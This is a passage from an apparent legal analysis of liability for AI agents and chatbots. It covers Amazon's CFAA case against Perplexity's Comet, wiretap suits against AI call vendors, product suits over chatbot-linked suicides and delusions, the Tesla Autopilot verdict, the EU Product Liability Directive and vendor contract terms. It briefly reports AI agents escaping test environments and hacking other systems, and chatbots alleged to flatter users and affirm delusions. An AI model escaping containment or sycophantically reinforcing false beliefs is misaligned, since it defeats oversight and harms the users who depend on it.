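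The judges found further support in the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguities in criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, and its words must mean the same in a private lawsuit as in a prosecution. A reading that made Perplexity liable to Amazon could therefore also make Perplexity a criminal. Smith added that it might expose users to prosecution for conspiracy or for helping Perplexity gain access. The judges thought that Congress, which had wanted to stop hacking, was unlikely to have meant to criminalise shopping with an AI agent.

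Lenity is a good reason for caution, but it limits what the ruling shows about other laws. A plaintiff suing for negligence or breach of contract does not have to overcome a presumption against criminal liability, so the judge could accept everything the Ninth Circuit said about Comet and still hold Perplexity responsible for choosing the wrong kettle.

The judges reached the same result under the California statute, where their reasoning is harder to accept. That statute defines access to include causing input to a computer, and it punishes anyone who knowingly and without permission causes access. Smith accepted that the definition might be broader than the federal one, but said the question was still which person accessed the computer or caused the access, and concluded that it was the user. An event can have two causes, and the opinion doesn't explain why Perplexity, whose servers choose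 the steps, did not also cause the access.

Amazon also offered only weak evidence of harm. It said the Assistant might not select the best price or delivery method, but the judges considered the link between this and losing customers too remote. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon's.

### How the judges distinguished *Power Ventures*

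An earlier Ninth Circuit decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), seemed to favour Amazon. Power Ventures ran a website that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. In a promotion, it rewarded users who invited others to join and caused messages to go to their friends within Facebook. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter, but Power continued. The court held Power liable under the CFAA for what it did after the letter, even though users had agreed to share the promotion.

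Chesney's order followed the same pattern, in which the user consents and the website owner refuses. The appeal judges said the 2016 decision had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and had dealt mainly with authorisation. Because nobody in that case had disputed who accessed the computers, the decision did not settle the question for Comet.

Smith wrote that the cases differed in "several respects" but developed only this one, and acknowledged that the 2016 opinion implied Power had accessed Facebook's servers. The facts supported a better distinction, because Power's own computers connected to Facebook, while Perplexity's servers, on the record before the judges, never connected to Amazon. Power also switched internet addresses to get around a block. The alleged update to Comet resembles that evasion, but evading a block is better evidence that someone lacked permission than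 of who accessed the site.

Perplexity had a favourable precedent of its own in *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022). A federal trial judge found that a company had not accessed Facebook's computers when its browser extension collected data that Facebook had already sent to users. The Ninth Circuit did not think this case settled the matter either, because the Assistant moves around Amazon's site instead of passively recording what appears.

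*Power Ventures* remains binding in the Ninth Circuit, so if the maker of an AI agent is the one entering a website's computers, a letter from the website's owner can still end the maker's permission, whatever the users want.

### Rehearing, an amended complaint and Meta's Muse

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 August to reconsider, arguing that the judges had not deferred to Chesney's findings of fact and had refused to apply an earlier Ninth Circuit decision, according to MLex (2026). MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* describes Amazon's example of an order for paper towels, in which Perplexity's "reasoning layer" chooses Amazon. The example helps Amazon because it is odd to say that a person intentionally entered a shop that someone else's software picked. It helps less when the user asked for Amazon by name.

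The court rejected the request on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). In its ruling, the court predicted who will win one case and addressed only the access requirement in two statutes. That is narrower than the conclusion Rijo (2026) drew in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, that retailers and publishers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar. Smith expressly left open whether Perplexity could control the Assistant in a way that amounted to entering Amazon's servers. The opinion also leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions under other law, including tort law (which covers civil wrongs such as negligence). According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

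The case returned to the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the Ninth Circuit that was inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. If Amazon can prove that those servers connected to its computers, the August ruling will lose its main factual basis, and the case will look much more like *Power Ventures*.

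Amazon had also just begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Users who tried to shop with Muse saw a notice that an unauthorised AI agent was breaking the Conditions of Use they had accepted. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta has said that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods. Constantin describes both of Amazon's moves as relying on contract law, the route left open by the Ninth Circuit's footnote, instead of hacking law.

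### What the ruling means for users

Civil liberties groups welcomed the decision. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* notes that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law. McCarthy thought the judges had replaced a bad precedent with a better one. In comments on the same post, the law professor Eric Goldman asked where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users. Amazon might sue them if they are the ones who enter its computers.

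A hacking claim would probably fail against an ordinary customer who uses an AI agent to view their own account, even if the website's terms forbid it. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court held that a person who is allowed to see certain information does not break the CFAA by obtaining it for an improper purpose, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains. The Court also warned that applying the CFAA to every breach of a website's terms would criminalise "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity", a passage quoted in IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*.

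But the Ninth Circuit did not decide this, because it never reached the question of authorisation. Amazon could argue that a notice like the one Muse users saw has the same effect as Facebook's letter to Power. The customer would answer that the notice withdraws permission for the AI agent, which in law cannot enter anything, and leaves the customer's own permission in place. A customer whose account Amazon had closed would have a much weaker answer.

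Breach of contract is the more realistic risk. Amazon would seldom find it worthwhile to sue over a single purchase, but it can close an account the customer relies on. It might also claim that Perplexity induced customers to break their contracts, one of the torts the August ruling does not cover.

Goldman sees good arguments on both sides. If every website could set legally binding conditions on entry, people would have to check the terms of each site they visited or risk being sued. But Amazon had stated its wishes very clearly, and website owners need some legal backing against hostile traffic.

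### Whether system design decides the case

The same request to buy a kettle can lead to different results depending on where the software runs:

| Design | Whose computer contacts the shop | Who probably accesses the shop's computers |
|---|---|---|
| Browser on the user's computer, model on the maker's servers, as with Comet | The user's | The user, as the Ninth Circuit held |
| Browser and model on the maker's servers, using the user's password | The maker's | The maker, if a judge follows *Power Ventures* |
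| Browser and model on the user's computer | The user's | The user |

The user makes the same request in all three designs, and the maker's servers choose every step in the first two. Yet the maker may be treated as a hacker in one of those two and as uninvolved in the other. A company can therefore change its legal position by moving the browser to the customer's computer, even though the shop sees no difference. This is tolerable in a law about breaking into computers, where it matters who gets in, but it would be a poor test for who should pay when an AI agent orders the wrong medicine.

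The outcome is uncertain even for the second design. Goldman points to the *Cablevision* case, in which a cable company let customers record television programmes on the company's equipment. The court held that the customer who pressed the button made the copy. A judge who applied that reasoning to computer access could treat the user as the one who enters an online shop, even when the maker's servers make the connection.

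*Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007) went the other way. Ticketmaster won against RMG, which, according to Goldman, supplied ticket brokers with software for buying up scarce tickets and helped them avoid blocks by sending their requests through many internet addresses. Goldman expects courts to look more closely at what the makers of AI agents do for their users, and to treat a maker as the legal actor beyond some undefined point. That could reconcile the cases, but he warns that it would also produce inconsistent results and high defence costs.

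Sometimes there is no separate user to blame. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as soon as that month, according to Reuters. No court appears to have ruled on who accessed those systems. In the US, the companies could not blame a customer, but a claimant under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would still have to prove that the companies accessed the systems intentionally.

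### When an AI system is on the telephone line

Courts face a similar question in wiretapping cases about AI, but they apply a different test. The California Invasion of Privacy Act punishes anyone who secretly learns the contents of a communication in transit without the consent of everyone taking part, and victims can claim $5,000 for each violation without proving a loss. A participant cannot wiretap their own conversation under this provision, although another section forbids recording confidential calls without everyone's consent. A vendor that supplies AI for a business's calls therefore wants the judge to treat it as the business's tool, while the caller's lawyers will argue that the vendor is a third party listening in.

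In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had called the customer service lines of companies such as Verizon and Hulu sued over a Google product that transcribed and analysed calls and suggested replies to staff. Judge Rita Lin, who is also hearing *Mobley*, refused to dismiss the case in February 2025. She asked whether Google could use the calls for its own purposes, and did not require evidence that it had. Google's terms barred it from training its models on the data without the business customer's permission, but that did not help Google, because a company that needs permission to use data is usually able to use it.

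*Taylor v. ConverseNow* concerned an AI voice assistant that took phone orders for restaurants. Taylor had called a Domino's to order pizza and given her name, address and card details. In August 2025 Judge Susan Illston let her wiretap claim go forward. Taylor alleged that ConverseNow used callers' data to improve its own products, so her claim relied less than the one against Google on what the vendor was merely able to do with the data. Neither judge found that a vendor had broken the law.

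Some judges in California use a narrower test, under which a vendor remains the business's tool unless it uses the data for itself. Suppose three vendors answer calls for the same restaurant. One installs software on the restaurant's own computer and receives no data, so it is a tool under either test. Another trains its models on the calls, so it is a third party under either test. The third stores the calls on its servers but has promised not to use them. It is a third party if being able to use the data is enough, and a tool if the caller must show actual use.

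The text of the statute supports the capability test. One clause punishes learning what people say in a call, and a separate clause punishes using that information. The second clause would add little if a vendor had to use the information to violate the first. The test also helps callers, who cannot see what a vendor does with a recording before they sue. But almost any company that stores calls on its servers could use them, so the test treats many vendors as third parties even if they use the data only to serve their customers. It also does not account for a vendor's promise not to use the data for other purposes, even if the business could enforce that promise.

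Perplexity would fare much worse under this kind of test because it receives screenshots of its users' pages. Smith could treat the screenshots as secondary because the CFAA claim depended on who entered the computer, whereas the wiretap law protects what people say to each other.

Taylor's case raises a further difficulty because the software spoke with her and took her order. ConverseNow could argue that she was speaking to it directly, so nobody was eavesdropping, but it cannot easily argue at the same time that it was only Domino's tool.

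## Injury to users: chatbots and driving systems as products

Amazon failed to stop Perplexity's Comet under the hacking laws because the appeal judges held that Comet's users, not Perplexity, had entered Amazon's computers. But a product liability claim can succeed against a company even if the injured person was using its product. American families have brought such claims over the deaths of people who had talked at length with chatbots. In August 2025 a Florida jury upheld a product liability claim over a car's driver-assistance system.

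### Products, defects and warnings

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, which summarises US case law, defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, count if they are distributed and used in a similar enough way. A chatbot is not tangible, so a plaintiff has to persuade the judge to treat it like a tangible product.

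A product has a manufacturing defect when it differs from its intended design, like one cracked bottle in a batch, and a design defect when the flaw is in the design itself. The chatbot cases mostly concern design defects, because the companies chose the features the plaintiffs complain about.

US courts use three main tests for a defective design, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI relies on all three. Suppose a chatbot remembers earlier conversations, and a user comes to believe that his neighbours are spying on him. The chatbot agrees, and weeks later it still treats the spying as fact. The user stops sleeping and ends up in hospital.

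| Test | What makes the design defective | The user's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer expectations | It is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in normal or foreseeable use | People do not expect a chatbot to confirm a delusion for weeks |
| Risk and benefit | Its dangers outweigh its benefits | Remembering this belief helped nobody |
| Reasonable alternative design | A practical change would have reduced the risk | The company could have stopped the chatbot from carrying such beliefs into new conversations |

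The choice of test affects how much evidence the user needs. Florida's Supreme Court favours the consumer expectations test, which a jury can often apply from its own experience. California, where most private suits against OpenAI are, allows either of the first two tests. If the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. But California courts reserve the consumer expectations test for products whose safety ordinary people can judge, and OpenAI could argue that few people know what to expect of a language model.

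A company can also be liable for failing to warn users about a danger it knew or should have known about. The plaintiff must show that a warning would have changed the outcome. That may be hard for the man in the example, who might have ignored a warning. It is easier if the warning would have reached a parent.

### Why plaintiffs aim at the design

American courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products. When a mother claimed that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son, a federal court rejected the product claim because the harm came from the ideas in the game. An appeals court refused to hold the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia strictly liable to readers who became seriously ill after relying on it. People who sue over what a chatbot wrote face the same objection. The company can also argue that the US Constitution protects the chatbot's sentences as speech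 or, less convincingly for text its own model wrote, that Section 230 applies.

A claim about a missing age check avoids much of this, because the company can add one without changing what the chatbot says.

Product claims also appeal to plaintiffs because liability is strict. Walters lost his negligence claim against OpenAI partly because he had no evidence of what a more careful company would have done. A plaintiff who wins on consumer expectations does not need that evidence. The advantage is much smaller under the alternative-design test, where the plaintiff needs an expert to describe a better system, which is close to the evidence Walters lacked. If a judge decides that a chatbot is a service, as the Hangzhou court did, the plaintiff has to prove fault.

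### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app where people talk to chatbots that play fictional people, celebrities or professionals. Sewell Setzer III began using it in April 2023. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he became dependent on it, withdrew from his family and left his school basketball team. He talked mostly with characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. A therapist who did not know about the app attributed his difficulties to social media. His parents took away his phone in February 2024, and he died by suicide five days later, at age 14.

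Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google. In the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), Judge Anne Conway let nearly all of her claims proceed:

| Claim | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | Allowed | Garcia complained of the app's features, as well as its words |
| Failure to warn | Allowed | She said she would have kept her son off the app had she known the danger |
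| Negligence | Allowed | Releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the company could control |
| Breach of a Florida law against online sexual conduct towards minors | Allowed | Neither side had argued the point in any detail |
| Deceptive trade practices | Allowed | Characters insisted that they were real people |
| Unjust enrichment | Allowed | The company had received subscription fees and her son's data |
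| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | There was no physical contact, and the conduct was not aimed at Garcia or done in her presence |

The company argued that Character.AI was a service, not a product. Conway held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app". She relied on a Florida case in which a pedestrian hit by a Lyft driver claimed that Lyft's app had distracted the driver. The court in that case treated the app as a product because the claim concerned the app itself, not any idea it expressed. The defects Garcia alleged were that Character.AI did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had characters imitate human habits such as stuttering.

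This distinction works well for the missing age check but less well for the human mannerisms, which consist of words. Conway also reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". That could be true of almost anything a chatbot says, since its output results from how the company built it. If judges took the reasoning that far, it would eliminate the exception for ideas. A narrower rule would require the plaintiff to name a design change that the company could make without banning an opinion or a subject, such as pausing the conversation when a child describes wanting to die.

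#### The free-speech defence

All the defendants argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case. Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared the characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court treats as protected speech, but had not explained how they were alike. Speech must express something, and Conway doubted that a language model's output did. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person has made an expressive choice when a company leaves decisions about online posts to a language model.

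The doubt is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether the output is protected speech. People can have a right to read a text regardless of who or what produced it, and a company that instructs a model to play a jealous queen makes a choice something like an author's. Even if the output is protected, the case wouldn't necessarily fail, because a company that publishes protected speech can still be required to check its customers' ages.

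#### Google's position

Google had neither made nor distributed the app, but Conway found that it might still be liable as a component supplier. Such a supplier is liable if its component is defective, or if it took a substantial part in building the component into the product and this made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed the underlying model and the computing power. Google would not have been liable on this basis if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google had made public.

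Conway also allowed a claim that Google had knowingly assisted the wrong. The founders had developed an earlier chatbot at Google, which refused to release it for safety reasons, and Google's researchers had warned that people might read too much into such a system's words. Conway thought these allegations could support an inference that Google actually knew the later app was defective. The inference is a stretch, because a general warning about chatbots does not amount to knowledge that a particular company's product lacked safeguards. Garcia's strongest point was the close connection between the companies. In August 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the startup's model and rehired both founders.

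The case settled before a jury heard it. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case but gave them 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). ABC 17 News reports that the settlement included the founders and Google, that the defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. Because of the settlement, no appeals court will review Conway's opinion.

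### The suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August, claiming wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege that OpenAI had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. This is a strong argument that a safer design was available, because the company had already built the technology. OpenAI could reply that recognising a request for song lyrics is much easier than recognising a teenager in danger.

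On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including how it blocks content. In its formal answer that November, it denied causing Raine's death. It said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had broken its terms of use by getting round its safeguards. Misuse is a weak defence to a product claim if the company could have foreseen it, and a company can foresee that teenagers will evade restrictions. The messages urging him to seek help are more useful to OpenAI, since they suggest that further messages might have changed nothing. But they also suggest that the system could detect the danger, which raises the question of why OpenAI did not have it end the conversations.

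Other plaintiffs describe different injuries but similar features. Allan Brooks's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) alleges that ChatGPT drew a man with no history of mental illness into delusions. It blames a design that was "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic", the last meaning that the chatbot flattered and agreed with him. NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* reports a suit by a woman named Chesterton over persistent memory, imitation of human empathy and replies that affirm whatever the user feels. These features are harder to separate from the chatbot's words than a missing age check is. But training can change a chatbot's tendency to agree with users across every subject, so that tendency resembles a design feature more than an opinion.

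In February 2026, California judge Stephen Murphy agreed to have 12 suits against OpenAI managed together and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Despite that title, not all of the suits are about deaths. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five wrongful death claims among the eight cases the lawyers described. Four more plaintiffs sued in San Francisco on 14 October 2026, and Bernard and Hendrix report that their lawyers expect those cases to join the group.

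Some claimants never used ChatGPT. In August 2025 a man named Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Adams's estate alleges in state court that ChatGPT had convinced him that he had a divine purpose, and his own estate sued in federal court. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in April to pause the federal case, because the state proceedings would not resolve all its claims. Strict liability can protect bystanders if the company should have expected its product to endanger them, so Adams's estate does not need to show that she was a customer. It still has to show that ChatGPT's design caused the killing, even though Soelberg decided to kill her.

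OpenAI makes a similar point in a Florida federal case brought by a woman who says ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. This argument is stronger against a claim that OpenAI should have alerted the police than against a claim that the chatbot should not have helped, because a company can foresee that somebody will ask for help with violence without knowing about one user's plan.

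#### Florida's suit

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it named the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a personal defendant. The state claims defective design, failure to warn, negligence, deceptive trade practices, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. It alleges that ChatGPT imitates human compassion, lacks adequate age checks and safety testing, encourages compulsive use, and by default retains what users tell it. It also alleges that OpenAI never warned users that ChatGPT might suggest self-harm or violence unprompted.

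The product claims are the weakest part of the complaint. The state has to describe a safer design, but its main suggestion is a chatbot "without the harm-causing features", and a jury could not tell from that what OpenAI should have built. The state then weighs ChatGPT's benefits against dangers that include human extinction. That comparison is relevant to whether anyone should build advanced AI, but it has little to do with whether ChatGPT's memory or age checks were defective. The Raines' example of the copyright filter is much more useful.

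OpenAI responded that it had built protections for minors into its products. According to Benzinga, these include an age prediction tool, a more protective version for anyone whose age is in doubt, and parental controls.

#### Eight more states

The suits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October 2026 rely mainly on consumer protection law. The states accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They describe its agreeable manner and imitation of emotion as ways to keep people using it. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states also object to the collection of children's data and to AI agents that committed computer crimes, and Iowa has a separate claim about how OpenAI tests such agents.

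A state that sues OpenAI over misleading safety claims has to show that the company told the public something misleading, but not that ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI could defend one statement in Florida's complaint, "safety is core to our mission," as a general aspiration that nobody would take as a fact. Another, "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default," is closer to a claim about how ChatGPT performs, and a court can compare it with test results.

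The states want civil penalties, damages and orders changing how ChatGPT works. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models until OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values. Such an order would go far beyond correcting misleading statements, and a judge may well think that legislatures should decide the matter.

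OpenAI says that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants policies for the whole industry. In August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the states' complaints may predate this version, but also that the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of its protections did not work as intended. The families in the coordinated California cases could point to ChatGPT for Teens as the design that OpenAI should have offered earlier, because a 1974 decision of the California Supreme Court allows plaintiffs claiming strict liability to use a company's later safety improvement as evidence. Federal courts generally do not allow such evidence to prove a defect.

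Texas also sued OpenAI and Altman that October, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. No court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT is a defective product, and no trial date appears to have been announced in the coordinated cases.

### Practising law or medicine without a licence

Some plaintiffs claim that a chatbot did work reserved for licensed professionals. In March 2026 Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois. It alleges that ChatGPT acted as an unlicensed lawyer by helping a woman attack the settlement of her disability benefits case, which left the insurer to answer many filings. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a claim by the parents of a woman who died after ChatGPT allegedly drew up a plan for reducing her anti-seizure medicine, which they say was in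 effect practising medicine. Plaintiffs using this theory need not show that the advice was wrong, but they must connect the missing licence to a loss, and licensing laws are mostly for regulators to enforce. The parents can make that connection more easily, because a doctor would have been expected to supervise the change in medicine. Nippon Life was not ChatGPT's user, and its loss is the cost of answering filings that a person chose to submit. In both cases OpenAI can also argue that it publishes a general tool and treats nobody as a client or patient. Character.AI would find that argument harder to make because its app offered characters labelled as therapists, though Garcia did not specifically allege that her son believed they held licences.

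### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

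McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control, and he accepted responsibility. Tesla therefore blamed him. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot was defective because Tesla let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. They also argued that Tesla had not warned drivers adequately. Their case did not depend on the car being the only cause, because a company selling such a system should expect that drivers may stop paying attention.

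In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee 67 percent. It put the losses of Benavides's family at about $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million. Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share:

| | Full loss | Tesla's 33 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's family | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Compensation | $129 million | $42.6 million |
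| Punitive damages | | $200 million |
| Tesla's total | | $242.6 million |

More than four fifths of the $243 million verdict against Tesla over a fatal Autopilot crash is punitive damages, which punish a company rather than compensate the injured. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), she found that the trial evidence "more than supported" it.

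Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit was still pending in July 2026, when business groups filed briefs supporting the company. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible and that the jury held the driver mainly responsible. The driver's 67 percent share of responsibility does little to help Tesla here, because it had already reduced the compensation, and punitive damages depend on the company's own conduct. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) also wants the court to reject a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. If a design can be defective because it lacks an uncommon feature, a chatbot company cannot defend itself merely by showing that its rivals' products lacked it too.

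The size of the award can also be challenged under Florida law, which generally limits punitive damages to three times compensatory damages. The $200 million is within that limit if the limit is based on the full losses of $129 million, but well above it if based on Tesla's $42.6 million share.

The verdict is the clearest finding so far that a company was liable for an injury involving a system that acts with some independence. It is an imperfect guide to the chatbot cases because nobody disputed that a car is a product, and the company could not argue that steering is speech.

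### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

European Union legislation has settled much of what Conway had to work out. Directive 2024/2853 replaces a 1985 law and will apply to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or the company's servers. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Companies cannot contract out of liability to the injured person.

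Liability is strict, so an injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider foreseeable use, the needs of the people the product is meant for, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer remains liable for defects caused by updates it controls or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

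The rules on evidence address the problem that defeated or delayed many of the American claimants. Suppose a teenager in Lyon develops a serious psychiatric illness after months on a companion app. Once her family has shown that the claim is plausible, a judge can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as conversation logs and safety tests, while protecting trade secrets. If the company refuses, the judge must presume the app was defective. The same presumption applies if the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

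Even after receiving the documents, a family may find a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove because of technical complexity. The judge must then presume either one if the family shows that it is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed that defence.

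The Directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised damage to psychological health. It also covers damage to property, unless the property was used only for professional purposes, and loss of data, unless the data was used for professional purposes at all. Pure financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination are not grounds for a claim by themselves, so the Directive would not have helped Moffatt recover an airfare or Mobley challenge his rejections.

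Under these rules, a manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes because a third party, such as an inattentive driver, also contributed to the harm. Benavides's family could have claimed the whole loss from Tesla, which would then have had to pursue McGee for his share. However, the total would have been much smaller because the Directive does not provide for punitive damages.

The Directive leaves one of the problems in *Garcia* unresolved. Its recitals, the explanatory passages before the legal text, state that information, such as the content of e-books, is not a product. A company could argue that a chatbot's harmful advice is information, even though the system that wrote it is a product. The Lyon family would do better to base its claim on the app's lack of safeguards for minors than on particular replies.

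The new rules may also cover chatbots already on sale. According to the recitals, if an update or continued learning substantially modifies a product, it counts as newly placed on the market when the change happens. Companies will probably dispute which updates are substantial.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. Germany's government approved a bill in December 2025. If a state misses the deadline, an injured person there generally cannot rely on the Directive directly against a private company, but judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a companion proposal that would have eased the burden of proof in negligence claims over AI. People whose losses fall outside the Directive therefore still depend on each country's ordinary rules.

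## How the loss is divided among deployer, vendor, user and insurer

A judgment decides who must pay the injured person, but the company that pays may recover some of the money from its AI vendor or an insurer. Aesthetify lost in Hamm even though a contractor had built its chatbot, and any claim against the contractor would depend mainly on the contract between them. Some vendors, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, sell businesses access to their own models. Their standard terms leave most of a loss with the deployer.

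### Indemnities, caps, warranties and contribution

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's loss. A vendor that indemnifies a deployer against a kind of claim normally has to defend the deployer in court and pay any judgment. Common Paper, which analysed 16,000 signed business agreements, reports that indemnities mostly cover claims by outsiders, such as that the product infringes their intellectual property.

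A liability cap sets the most that one party can owe the other, often the fees paid over some period. A warranty is a promise about the product. A disclaimer removes promises that the law would otherwise add, such as a promise that the product is fit for its purpose.

If two companies are liable to the same person for the same harm and one pays more than its share, it can usually claim the excess from the other, even without a contract between them. This is called contribution. A deployer therefore cannot normally claim contribution from a vendor that was not liable to the injured person. Where each defendant pays only its own share, as Tesla had to in Florida, there is usually no excess to claim. A contract can also restrict contribution, and England's Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 leaves such restrictions in force, so a broadly worded liability cap may limit this claim too.

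### What vendors' standard terms provide

The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which apply to businesses that build on its Claude models, with the business agreement that OpenAI published in May 2025. A newer version of the OpenAI agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), so some clauses may have changed.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI, May 2025 |
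|---|---|---|
| Cap on liability | Fees from the previous 12 months | Payments in the 12 months before the event |
| Main exceptions to the cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence and wilful misconduct |
| Promise about quality | None; outputs come "as is" | The service will match its documentation |
| Who checks the outputs | The customer, who also decides when a person should review them | The customer |
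| Vendor's indemnity | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Customer's indemnity | Claims related to inputs, the customer's data or prohibited uses | Claims related to the customer's applications, its content or use in breach of the agreement |

Neither vendor's indemnity would reimburse an airline for false fare information, an employer for a biased ranking or a shop for an injury. The indemnities cover intellectual property claims, but with conditions. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), business customers lose the indemnity for outputs if they ignored or switched off relevant safety features.

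Anthropic also requires deployers to tell their users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. This clause could hurt a deployer in court, because it would be hard to argue that a false answer was unforeseeable after acknowledging in a contract that answers may be false. But passing the warning on to customers may help the deployer dispute that they reasonably relied on the answer.

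*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools. The documents consistently made users responsible for whether the output was correct and lawful. Replit, Cursor and JetBrains also required users to indemnify them against some claims.

Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* uses data from TermScout, a company that rates contracts. Among AI vendors, 88 percent capped their own liability and 38 percent capped the customer's, though Mack does not say how many AI contracts the data covered. Vendor caps were nearly as common in other online software contracts, at 81 percent. The gap was larger for warranties that the product would match its documentation, which appeared in 17 percent of AI contracts and 42 percent of the others.

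There is a reasonable case for capping a vendor's liability, because the vendor may not know whether its model will answer questions about recipes or gas boilers, and the deployer decides how much human review to pay for. But only the vendor can examine or retrain the model. A cap based on fees reflects neither consideration, because it depends on how much the deployer spends, not on how dangerous the use is. It also shrinks as models get cheaper.

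### A $5 million loss

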